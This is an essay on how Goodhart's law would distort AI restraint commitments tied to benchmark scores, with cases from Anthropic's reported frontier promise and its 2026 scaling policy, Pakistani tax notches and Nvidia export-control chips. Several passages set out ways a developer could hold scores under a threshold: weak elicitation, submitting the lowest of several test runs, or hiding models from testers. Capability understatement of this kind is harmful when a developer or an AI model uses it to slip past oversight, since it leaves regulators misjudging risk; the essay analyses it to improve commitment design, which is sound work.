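# Goodhart incentives in AI restraint commitments tied to benchmark scores

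## Benchmarks, frontier leads and Goodhart's law

A restraint commitment is a promise by an AI developer to limit, delay or pause the development or release of its models under stated conditions. Checking such a promise requires a way to tell how capable a model is, and the most readily available one is the model's score on a public test. But if a score decides whether a company may release its next product, the company has a reason to manage the score. Economists and social scientists have written about this problem since the 1970s, mostly under the name of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value as evidence once consequences depend on it. No public commitment tying restraint to a named score had appeared by late 2026, so the evidence on how one would work comes largely from proposals, from the way developers already treat tests, and from other fields such as monetary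 policy and policing.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. If a benchmark has 500 programming problems and a model solves 400, the model scores 80 percent. Because a single benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks, some organisations combine many benchmarks into a *composite index*, which gives each model a single number. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. The *frontier* is the highest capability level that any developer's models have reached, and a developer's *lead* is the distance between its best model and the best model of any rival.

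The last two terms depend on which models count. Suppose a company has released a model that scores 150 on some index and uses a stronger one, which scores 158, only internally. Its best rival has released a model that scores 152 and has no unreleased models. The company trails by 2 points if only released models count, but leads by 6 if all models do.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the automation of AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society might need the option to buy time, they wrote, but each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support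 an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate pace, but named no metric. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, a news report on the statement, described the situation in terms of game theory. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose two developers get 3 each if both slow down and 1 each if both race; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing gives a developer the higher payoff whatever its rival does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both race and get 1 each. Mutual promises can help only if each side can see whether the other keeps its word. Scores are attractive for this purpose because they are public and comparable across companies.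 But a developer that races while its scores suggest that it has slowed down gets 4 if its rival keeps its promise.

### Three promises tied to a score

The simplest promise to state is the *lead cap*, under which a developer agrees not to exceed the best rival's score by more than a stated margin, which may be zero. Suppose a company promises never to release a model that scores more than 2 points above the best model a rival has released. If the best rival model scores 150 and the company's new model scores 155, the company must wait until a rival releases a model that scores at least 153. Had the same model scored 152, the company could have released it immediately, so a lower measured score would let it release the model sooner.

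A *lead-conditional pause* applies only while the developer is ahead. For example, a company might promise to suspend large training runs whenever its best model, released or not, scores at least 5 points above any rival's best released model. If its model scores 158 and the rival's scores 152, the lead is 6 and the pause applies. If its model had scored 156 instead, the lead would be 4 and training would continue. Because a two-point difference can determine whether months of work continue, the developer benefits from making its lead look smaller than it is.

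Under a *score ceiling*, the developer promises not to pass a fixed score until it meets a stated safety milestone, whatever its rivals score. For instance, it might promise to have no model above 160, released or unreleased, until outside reviewers confirm that it can protect its models from theft. The developer can then put off the expense of that milestone if its highest-scoring model measures 159, but not if it measures 161.

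Under the lead cap and the lead-conditional pause, a higher score for a rival has the same effect as a lower score for the company itself. A company bound by either promise therefore has some reason to welcome a competitor's good result, while a company bound by a score ceiling does not.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, identifies his paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The paper, later reprinted as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, dealt with the troubles of a new system of monetary control that Britain had introduced in 1971.

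Goodhart later explained the background to his law in an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks began to guide policy with monetary targets. Each country chose the measure of the money supply that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income, and so to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 could be expected to weaken them somewhat, but the breakdown seemed worst in the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. Goodhart called his original statement of the law a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

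In the same account, Goodhart noted that authorities that have set a target often want to show success, so they may hold back even when they can see the regulated firms manipulating the result. Popular versions leave this point out. A government that had brokered a restraint agreement would likewise have its own reasons to accept a conveniently low score.

The American social psychologist Donald Campbell reached a broader conclusion at about the same time. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more apt it becomes to distort the processes it should monitor. In Chicago, for example, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census. Campbell thought they were right,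 because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while until recently hardly any political decision had depended on the census. He conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a study of auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was following Hoskin (1996), who had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Both versions are blunter than that of Goodhart, who spoke of a tendency and of a relation between two quantities. His version is more useful for restraint commitments, because the relation that matters there is between a model's score and what the model can do.

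### Four variants, applied to a promise of restraint

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relation between a metric and a goal can break down. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, so the regulator permits only states of the world in which a metric M reaches some threshold. A restraint commitment reverses the inequality. G is the AI model's real capability, M is its benchmark score, and the commitment permits only states in which M stays below a threshold.

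In **regressional** Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for an extreme value of the metric also selects for extreme error. This can undermine a lead cap even when everyone acts in good faith. If five rivals have equally capable models, each worth exactly 150 points, and each published score carries a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the five scores will average about 152.3, because the top score usually belongs to the rival with the luckiest error. A developer that honestly keeps level with "the best rival's score" will therefore be 2.3 points ahead of all five in actual capability, on average.

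Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of metric avoids this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, treats it as the easiest variant to beat because one can "just use Bayes", that is, correct each score for its expected error. The two positions are compatible because the drafters of a lead cap could subtract 2.3 points from the top rival's score and be right on average, but any single comparison would still be uncertain.

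Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relation that held over the observed range fails outside it. For example, the drafters of a score ceiling might have data on models scoring between 130 and 150 points. Models at 130 can finish two-hour jobs unaided, those at 140 jobs of just under three hours, and those at 150 four-hour jobs. A straight line fits these figures well and predicts eight-hour jobs at 190, so the drafters set the ceiling there. But a curve that doubles every 20 points fits equally well and predicts sixteen-hour jobs at 190. If that curve is correct, a developer can keep the commitment and still build a system that finishes jobs twice as long as the drafters intended.

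The other form of the extremal variant is a change of regime. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. A benchmark has a similar problem when models solve nearly all of its tasks. If one developer scores 98 percent and another 99, the measured lead is 1 point however far apart the models are, and a 2-point cap on leads can no longer constrain anyone.

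In the **causal** variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between score and capability, even without noise or extrapolation. The regulator may act on a cause that score and capability share. If the parties to an agreement all limit themselves to the same amount of computing power for training, they remove one of the main reasons scores and capabilities rose together. The remaining differences in their scores will come more from other factors, such as familiarity with the test format, and will be weaker evidence of capability than before. The regulator may also act on a step between capability and score, for example by limiting how long a model may work on each test question, which lowers scores without making the model less capable.

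In the most direct case, the regulator simply sets the score. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a teacher who alters grades, and add that the case changes if the teacher answers to somebody else. This matters for unilateral promises, where the developer is its own regulator. A company that sincerely wants restraint can still adjust its testing until the score looks right and mistake the result for restraint. If it does this to satisfy an outside overseer, the case belongs to the next variant.

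In **adversarial** Goodhart, a second party with its own goals reacts to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant connect Campbell's law with one form of this, in which the agent knows which metric the regulator will use and makes its own selection first. A developer under a ceiling of 160 might have a model whose true capability is 162. If test error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the model will score 160 or below on a single test about 25 percent of the time. Without falsifying any score, the developer could raise its chance of passing to about 69 percent by preparing four slightly different versions, testing each once and submitting the lowest result, assuming that the errors are independent.

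Another form is the cobra effect, named after a (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The regulator rewards a metric, and the agent finds another way to influence it, through a cause that was constant or unobserved when the regulator first studied the metric. For AI scores, the obvious candidate is *elicitation*, the effort spent on prompts, tools and fine-tuning to get a model's best performance on a test. As long as every developer wants a high score, elicitation is high everywhere and nobody needs to measure it. A penalty on high scores gives developers a reason to reduce it. If weak elicitation lowers a model's score by 5 points, the company in the lead-cap example can move from 155 to 150 without changing the model.

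The damage done by pressure for low scores depends on how far scores can diverge from capability. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising a metric is merely useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal, with long tails favouring the harmful case. Their result concerns measures that are pushed up, but the reasoning should also apply to scores that are pushed down. If developers can understate a score by only a few points, extra pressure produces no further restraint and does little other harm. But if they can keep an entire model away from testers, the gap has no obvious limit, and pressure for low scores may lead them to hide their most capable systems.

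### Up for customers, down for the promise

Most complaints about benchmark gaming concern inflated scores, because a high score attracts customers, investors and staff. Campbell describes an older example of score inflation, a programme in Texarkana in which private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school and were paid according to the children's gains on a test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught the answers to specific questions that would appear in the final test.

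A restraint promise rewards a low score, and there are also precedents for pushing numbers down. Studies cited by Campbell reported that after President Nixon's well-publicised crackdown on crime, police held the crime figures down by failing to record some offences and moving others into less serious categories. Campbell regarded this case as well documented. He also reported, as rumour, that some school programmes gave the first test in a way that kept scores as low as possible, so that later gains would look larger. The rumour is the closer parallel to an AI developer that tests its own model carelessly, but it is weaker evidence.

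Outsiders can usually catch an inflated benchmark score more easily than a suppressed one. An honest high score requires ability, so inflating a score takes some trick, such as using leaked questions, which a fresh set of questions will often expose. A low score requires only a lack of effort. To challenge it, an outsider has to get a better result out of the same model, which takes access and skill.

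Both pressures can act on one company at the same time. Suppose each published point is worth $10 million in sales, and breaking the 2-point lead cap would force a delay costing $100 million. If the line is at 152 and the company's model can score 155, publishing 152 forgoes $30 million but saves $100 million, so the company holds the score down. If the line were at 170, nothing would restrain the company from chasing every point. If the model were 12 points over the line, the company would do better to publish the full score and accept the delay, since hiding 12 points would cost $120 million. On these figures, a company is tempted to under-report when its model can score up to 10 points above the line, which is the delay cost divided by the value of a point. An observer who knows only that developers like high scores will therefore put too much trust in a score just under the line.

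### A poor proxy, a spoiled proxy and a broken promise

A restraint commitment can fail because its benchmark score was a poor proxy from the start, and critics are likely to blame many such failures wrongly on Goodhart's law. For example, a commitment meant to guard against AI systems automating AI research would miss its purpose if it were tied to a benchmark of school exam questions, even if every developer tested its models honestly. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats choosing a metric close to the true goal as a separate problem from the distortion that comes with using it.

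Goodhart's law concerns a proxy that used to work and then stopped working. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the law refers to real statistical regularities, not spurious ones, that depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Benchmark scores fit this description, since they reflect capability as well as they do partly because developers have competed to make them high. A restraint commitment changes that arrangement.

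An open breach is a different problem. If a company has promised to stay at or below 152, publishes a score of 155 and releases the model anyway, the metric has worked, because everyone can see the breach. The commitment lacked a penalty large enough to matter, and a better benchmark would not have fixed that.

Determining whether a benchmark was always a poor proxy or became one under pressure requires data from before the commitment. Suppose independent testers keep a private set of tasks and run it on every major model, with full elicitation, for two years before the commitment and two years after. If the public score never predicted the private results, it was always a poor proxy. If it predicted them well until the commitment and badly afterwards, pressure is the likely cause, especially if the score still predicts private results for developers who made no commitment. Goodhart relied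 on a rough version of this comparison when he observed that the monetary measures chosen as targets had broken down worse than the others. This test works only if the commitment names a score. If a developer has said only that it will not advance "the frontier", even an obvious breach can be disputed, because each side can choose the models and benchmarks that support its case.

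## Anthropic's reported promise not to advance the frontier

The closest known commitment to a lead cap is a promise that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly made in private during the company's early years. No document containing the promise has surfaced, and people who spoke with Amodei or worked for him disagree about whether he made it. In 2026 Anthropic published a commitment to a lead-conditional pause. Both commitments give the company an incentive to appear not to lead, although no evidence has emerged that it acted on that incentive.

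### The private conversations

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. He left a conversation with Amodei believing that the company had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", and said so online. The comment later disappeared, but other people had quoted it. It is unclear whether the conversation took place before or after September 2023, when Anthropic published its first safety policy.

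Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, gave a fuller account once he saw that Moskovitz was willing to discuss it. He recalled talking with Amodei at some length in late October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. As he understood it, Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but "would only release access to second-best models". It would wait for a competitor to release a stronger model and then catch up. He thought Anthropic's early releases had fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was still substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

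Both accounts describe a cap on released models, but the caps differ. Suppose the best public model from any rival scores 150 on some index. On Gwern's account, Anthropic could release a model that scores 149 but not one that scores 151. On Moskovitz's account, 151 would probably be acceptable, because one point is hardly a meaningful advance, but 160 would not. Neither cap would stop Anthropic from training a model that scored 170 and keeping it in-house.

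Others remember nothing so definite. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023 and had talked regularly with senior staff before then, wrote that the strategy he had heard about before joining was to "think carefully about when to do releases" and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. He could recall hearing of a promise only once, from an outsider who had heard it from another outsider, and he attributed the story to honest miscommunication as it passed from person to person. A critic replied that a different employee had described the idea as widespread in 2022. Hubinger knew what that employee had said and thought the critic had misdescribed it. Several other employees told another critic at a social event that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been a de facto priority for a time.

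Those replies came from employees speaking for themselves. Anthropic as a company does not appear to have confirmed or denied the promise.

Gwern was describing a conversation from well over a year earlier, and he had already seen Moskovitz's version, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Still, both men had spoken to Amodei directly, and Hubinger, who was not present, cannot rebut what they recall. A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, had formed the same impression. Some early supporters therefore probably believed they had heard a promise. It is much harder to establish whether Amodei meant to make one. He may have spoken loosely, they may have read too much into his words, or he may have meant it and later changed his mind. Some critics suspect that he misled them deliberately,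 but the recollections alone are not enough to establish that.

### What Anthropic said in public

Amodei's public statements from the same period were more guarded. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than those of other organisations. He wanted to do safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration of late 2022, but had afterwards done "a lot of things to stay on the frontier". These remarks are compatible with a cap, because a company can stay on the frontier without moving it, but Amodei did not commit to a cap in them.

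Anthropic's March 2023 statement of its views on safety comes closer to what Gwern described. Anthropic wrote that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. This is good evidence that Anthropic once held back a model partly because of how capable its rivals' released models were. But the statement explains one past decision and does not commit the company to repeating it.

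Critics also point to a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". They doubt that a company would raise billions of dollars on that prospect while promising never to release the best product. Gwern saw no direct contradiction, because a company can train far better models than its competitors without releasing its best one to the public. If he is right, the promise did not limit the race to train better models, and public scores would not have shown outsiders how far ahead Anthropic was.

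### Claude 3 Opus against two versions of GPT-4

The dispute became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released the Claude 3 model family. In its announcement, the company claimed that the family "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and described the largest model, Claude 3 Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence".

To support the claim, Anthropic published a table that compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. A note under the table acknowledged that Microsoft researchers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, after optimising the prompts. The figures below are percentages of questions answered correctly on five of the benchmarks, with the Microsoft results added where they exist.

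| Benchmark | Subject | Claude 3 Opus | Original GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo, optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge across 57 subjects | 86.8 | 86.4 | 90.1 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 50.4 | 35.7 | – |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 95.0 | 92.0 | 95.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 60.1 | 52.9 | 68.4 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 84.9 | 67.0 | 87.8 |

Opus leads the original GPT-4 on all five benchmarks, by an average of 8.6 points. It trails GPT-4 Turbo on all four benchmarks that allow a comparison, by an average of 3.7 points. The release would therefore breach a strict cap on Anthropic's lead over the original GPT-4, but not one on its lead over GPT-4 Turbo. In the online debate, a defender of Anthropic argued that Opus did worse than the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo and, except on GPQA, not much better than the original GPT-4.

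That defence has two weaknesses. It understates the programming result, where Opus was 17.9 points ahead of the original GPT-4. The Turbo scores also depended on elaborate prompts that Anthropic had not used for Opus, so the last column partly reflects better prompting. The comparison with the original GPT-4 was slightly uneven too, but in GPT-4's favour, because on GSM8K and MATH it was given a few worked examples before each question and Opus was given none.

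Whether the release broke the promise could also depend on which benchmarks count. Suppose the promise had allowed an average lead of up to 5 points over the original GPT-4. Releasing Opus would have broken it if all five benchmarks in the table counted, but not if only MMLU, GSM8K and MATH did, since Opus's average lead on those three was 3.5 points. Neither Moskovitz's account nor Gwern's mentions any benchmark, so neither establishes which calculation is right.

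The word "meaningfully" in Moskovitz's wording adds another difficulty. The lead of 0.4 points on MMLU would hardly count, while the 14.7 points on GPQA might, especially for somebody who worries about AI systems doing scientific research. One participant in the debate thought that Anthropic had advanced the frontier slightly at most and had overhyped it in its marketing. Another came to believe over the following weeks that the advance had been meaningful, although the published scores had not changed.

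### Broken promise or exaggerated launch

The critics' strongest argument holds whatever the scores. If Opus did not outperform its peers, the announcement was misleading, and if it did, Anthropic had misled the people who expected it to hold back. One critic added that such a promise is enforceable only if outsiders can take a company at its word when it claims to have moved the frontier. Otherwise the company can tell customers that it leads and worried investors that it does not.

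Anthropic's defenders answered that marketing departments everywhere exaggerate, and that leaders and technical staff often disagree with their own company's advertising. On this view, the promise should be judged by the model's capabilities. A model comparable to one OpenAI had released a year earlier could even count as behind the frontier, since OpenAI was presumably preparing something stronger. This last claim depends on counting OpenAI's unreleased models, which neither account of the promise did.

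Anthropic's advertising for Opus conflicts with both versions of the promise. The evidence does not show that Opus itself broke the promise as Moskovitz remembered it, because that version depends on a word nobody defined. Gwern's stricter version is harder to reconcile with the launch, since Anthropic presented Opus as the best model available and put the contrary evidence in a note.

When it launched Opus in March 2024, Anthropic highlighted the comparison in which it led. A company anxious to appear within a lead cap would have compared Opus with GPT-4 Turbo under the best available prompts and reported that Opus trailed. So the commercial reward for appearing to lead outweighed any benefit of appearing to follow, as one would expect when a promise is unwritten and carries no penalty.

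If the promise ever existed, it has probably lapsed. Critics observe that Anthropic's later releases have routinely claimed to advance the frontier. Nathan Calvin, another critic, listed Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place" among his complaints, which thezvi reproduced in the 2026 blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. By Gwern's account, the company's public models were meant to be in second place.

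### The lead condition of 2026

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, tied restraint to danger and did not mention staying behind other developers. In it, the company accepted that it would have to stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. Hubinger considered this a clearer replacement for the company's loose earlier strategy. Some critics of the Claude 3 release felt that Anthropic had moved from not pushing the frontier to pushing it whenever it judged this safe, without ever announcing the change.

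Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and made restraint depend partly on the company's rivals. An appendix on competitors describes a scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", in which Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In that scenario, the company will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it cannot yet make that argument, it will delay building and releasing models, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

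Unreleased models count on both sides, because the conditions cover models that companies have developed or will soon develop. For now, Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

This duty to delay applies only when Anthropic has a significant lead. Anthropic separately promises that if every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match their level of risk reduction and delay until it does. But if Anthropic lacks a significant lead and even one such competitor has weak safeguards, the appendix requires no delay.

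Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that he did not think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. That headline slightly overstates the change, because a much narrower promise to delay remains in the appendix.

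Another reason bears directly on Goodhart's law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the old policy rewarded Anthropic for not declaring that a model had reached a danger threshold, because the declaration would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. This could give a misleading picture of the risk. GovAI offers no example of Anthropic withholding such a declaration, but the judgement was already difficult to make. Two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, while conceding that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's risks.

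Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some readers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally.

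Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The latest version found, *Responsible Scaling Policy* version 3.4 (2026), keeps the lead condition word for word. Since version 3.1, the policy has also said that the company may pause in other circumstances. In late 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had halted general releases and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks. Amodei described the training delay as proactive in an essay on pacing AI development.

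The revisions did change the threshold for automated research, which is meant to match the definition of a highly capable model and so affects when the lead condition can apply. Under version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. A model also reaches it if AI progress is twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. AI tools that only keep progress at its usual pace don't meet this second condition, even if progress would have slowed to half that pace without them. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

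### Who decides that Anthropic leads

The policy contains no benchmark or margin for measuring a lead. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will then "use our best judgment". The company had already moved away from fixed tests in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance for its danger thresholds, saying that they could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often. Because the lead condition names no score, Anthropic cannot satisfy it by slightly lowering a test result, but outsiders also have no score to check it against.

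Like a lead cap, the lead condition in the 2026 policy lets Anthropic proceed sooner if it judges its lead to be small. A cap tied to scores would give Anthropic an incentive to show low scores, such as a table in which Opus trailed GPT-4 Turbo, while the 2026 policy gives it an incentive to believe that its lead is small, because Anthropic would lose out from a delay.

Uncertainty about the size of its lead can free Anthropic from the obligation to delay, just as a small lead can, because the condition requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model without the required safety argument, and thinks it 70 percent likely that no rival is close. If clear evidence means 90 percent confidence, it need not delay. A thorough investigation of its rivals would settle the question, with a 70 percent chance of confirming the lead and triggering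 a delay. If the delay would cost $1 billion, the investigation has an expected cost of $700 million, while not investigating costs nothing. A company in this position has a financial reason not to investigate, and it can avoid doing so without lying.

The condition also gives Anthropic less reason than the old policy did to play down a model's danger when rivals are close, because the company can then admit that the model is highly capable without triggering a pause. The incentive returns when Anthropic is well ahead, because it can then avoid a delay by doubting either its lead or its model's capability.

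Anthropic built in some checks. If it considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly because other developers pose risks anyway, it must explain how its models compare with theirs. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must approve the report. Outside reviewers must examine any heavily redacted report that covers a highly capable model. These checks make a careless or self-serving judgement easier to challenge, but the reviewers couldn't establish that Anthropic was wrong about its lead without knowing about other companies' unreleased models.

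## Staying just below the rival's score

Anthropic's lead condition lets the company judge whether it leads. A lead cap tied to a published score would remove most of that discretion, but it would create a sharp threshold. With a margin of 2 points and the best rival at 150, a company could immediately release a model that scores 152.0 but might have to wait months to release one that scores 152.1. Tax economists call this kind of jump a *notch*, and they have measured how people behave around one.

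### Tax notches in Pakistan

*Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) describes notches as points where a small change in behaviour causes a sudden jump in the tax somebody owes. Pakistan's income tax in the late 2000s had many of them, because each bracket applied a single rate to a person's whole income. At 500,000 rupees, earning one more rupee cost a self-employed person 12,500 rupees in tax. Somebody who earned 505,000 rupees would have taken home more by earning 5,000 less, so nobody who understood the rules and could adjust their income had a reason to stay at 505,000.

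Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, estimated how many people avoided that range using every personal tax return filed in Pakistan for 2006 to 2009, about 4 million. For each notch, they fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of incomes, leaving out those near the cutoff, to estimate how many people would have reported each income without the notch. A surplus of people just below the cutoff, which economists call *bunching*, and a shortfall just above it indicate how many moved.

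*Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, Waseem's thesis, contains the full version of the study and reports a surplus of people at every notch. At the four higher notches analysed most closely, the surplus was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number of people the fitted curve predicts in a band 500 rupees wide. The most responsive people had cut their reported incomes by about 10 percent. Yet 51 to 86 percent of the people expected in the ranges where earning less would have left them with more after tax were still there, probably because they had not noticed the notch or found it costly to adjust. These figures are for self-employed people who did not report their income in round thousands. About 90 percent of wage earners, whose employers usually report their pay to the government, did not respond to the notches.

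An AI developer that tests its own models and publishes the results is more like the self-employed than the wage earners. It also makes only a few major releases a year, each worth far more to it than a tax bill, so it would rarely overlook the limit. A lead cap would therefore probably produce a stronger response than the Pakistani notches did, but the response would be harder to detect. Kleven and Waseem could see the surplus because thousands of people reported incomes near each cutoff, whereas a single model scoring 151.9 under a limit of 152 doesn't prove that its developer held the score down.

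People can get below a cutoff by earning less or by reporting less. Another chapter of Waseem's thesis tries to separate the two for Pakistani companies, which owed either 35 percent of their profit or 0.5 percent of their turnover, whichever was more. The tax switched from one to the other where profit was 1.43 percent of turnover. Reported profits clustered sharply at that point, and the cluster disappeared in 2008, when the government abolished the turnover tax for a year. The chapter concludes that the companies had mostly changed the costs they reported, since the switch barely altered the reward for producing more. That conclusion depends on an economic model of the companies' choices, but it suggests that when a company controls its own figures, those figures may change much more than its actual activity does.

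A delay that grows gradually with the score might reduce the problem. In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose an alternative tax schedule that in effect replaced each notch with changes in the rate on additional income. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem 2012), an earlier version of the study, found that the bunching vanished where notches disappeared and that the new schedule produced no statistically significant bunching. A lead cap could likewise add three days of delay for every tenth of a point above the line. A model at 152.1 would then wait three days instead of several months, so its developer would have little reason to lower the score. But a model at 155 would wait 90 days, and its developer could still shorten that by three days for every tenth of a point it took off the score.

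### Chips designed to fit under a limit

US export controls on AI chips set a similar threshold, and Nvidia designed chips to stay below it. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to China if they reached both a limit on processing power and a limit on the speed of data exchange with other chips. The speed limit was 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the speed of Nvidia's A100. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800 from its newer H100 in much the same way, cutting the speed from 900 to 400.

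Slower links matter mainly when thousands of chips train one model together, and skilled engineers could work around much of the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 was released in December 2024 and scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, about a point below the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released two months earlier.

In October 2023 the department dropped the speed limit and set new limits on processing performance, both in total and relative to the chip's area. The new rules covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on the department's measure of total performance, just below one of the new limits for data-centre chips, 2,400. That December the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI work, she would control it the very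 next day. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

Nvidia broke no rule with these designs, and it openly described the A800 as meeting the government's test. The chip controls were an easier case than a lead cap would be, because anybody can check a chip's speed far more exactly than a model's capability, and one government department could change the metric without asking Nvidia. Even so, the first revision took a year. A lead cap among rival AI companies would need their agreement, or a referee they all accepted, for every change to the metric.

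### Who has made the promise

The effect of a lead cap depends on how many developers are under it. Suppose companies A and B have each released a model that scores 150, and only A has promised never to exceed its best rival's score. B then releases a model that scores 154. If A has an equally good model ready, it can release it the same day, and it can do the same when B reaches 158. The highest released score rises as fast as B can raise it. A gives up some weeks of sole lead and the publicity that comes with it, but it doesn't have to slow its research.

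If both companies make the promise and the margin is zero, the frontier stops advancing, because neither may go past 150 until the other does. If B had already been at 154 when the promise took effect, A could have climbed to 154, and both would have stopped there. This is the only version of the cap that halts progress among released models by itself. It is fragile, because one capable company outside the agreement can restart progress. Once an outsider releases a model at 157, both A and B may go to 157.

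Few companies would accept an indefinite halt, so a negotiated cap would probably include a margin. Suppose companies A and B may each exceed their best rival's score by 2 points. Starting from 150, A can release a model at 152, B can follow with 154, and A can then release one at 156, all without breaking the commitment. If the margin is *m* points and the lead changes hands *n* times a year, the frontier can rise by *m* × *n* points a year. A company that has used its full margin can't raise its score again until its best rival's score rises, because its limit depends on that score.

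### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that GPT-4 had led its index for about a year after the model's release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model had stayed on top for about seven weeks.

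A new leader every seven weeks means about 7.4 changes a year. A margin of 2 points, for example, would then let the frontier rise by about 15 points a year, roughly as fast as it rose with no cap. Epoch AI estimated growth at about 15 points a year after April 2024, and later at 14 points a year since September 2024.

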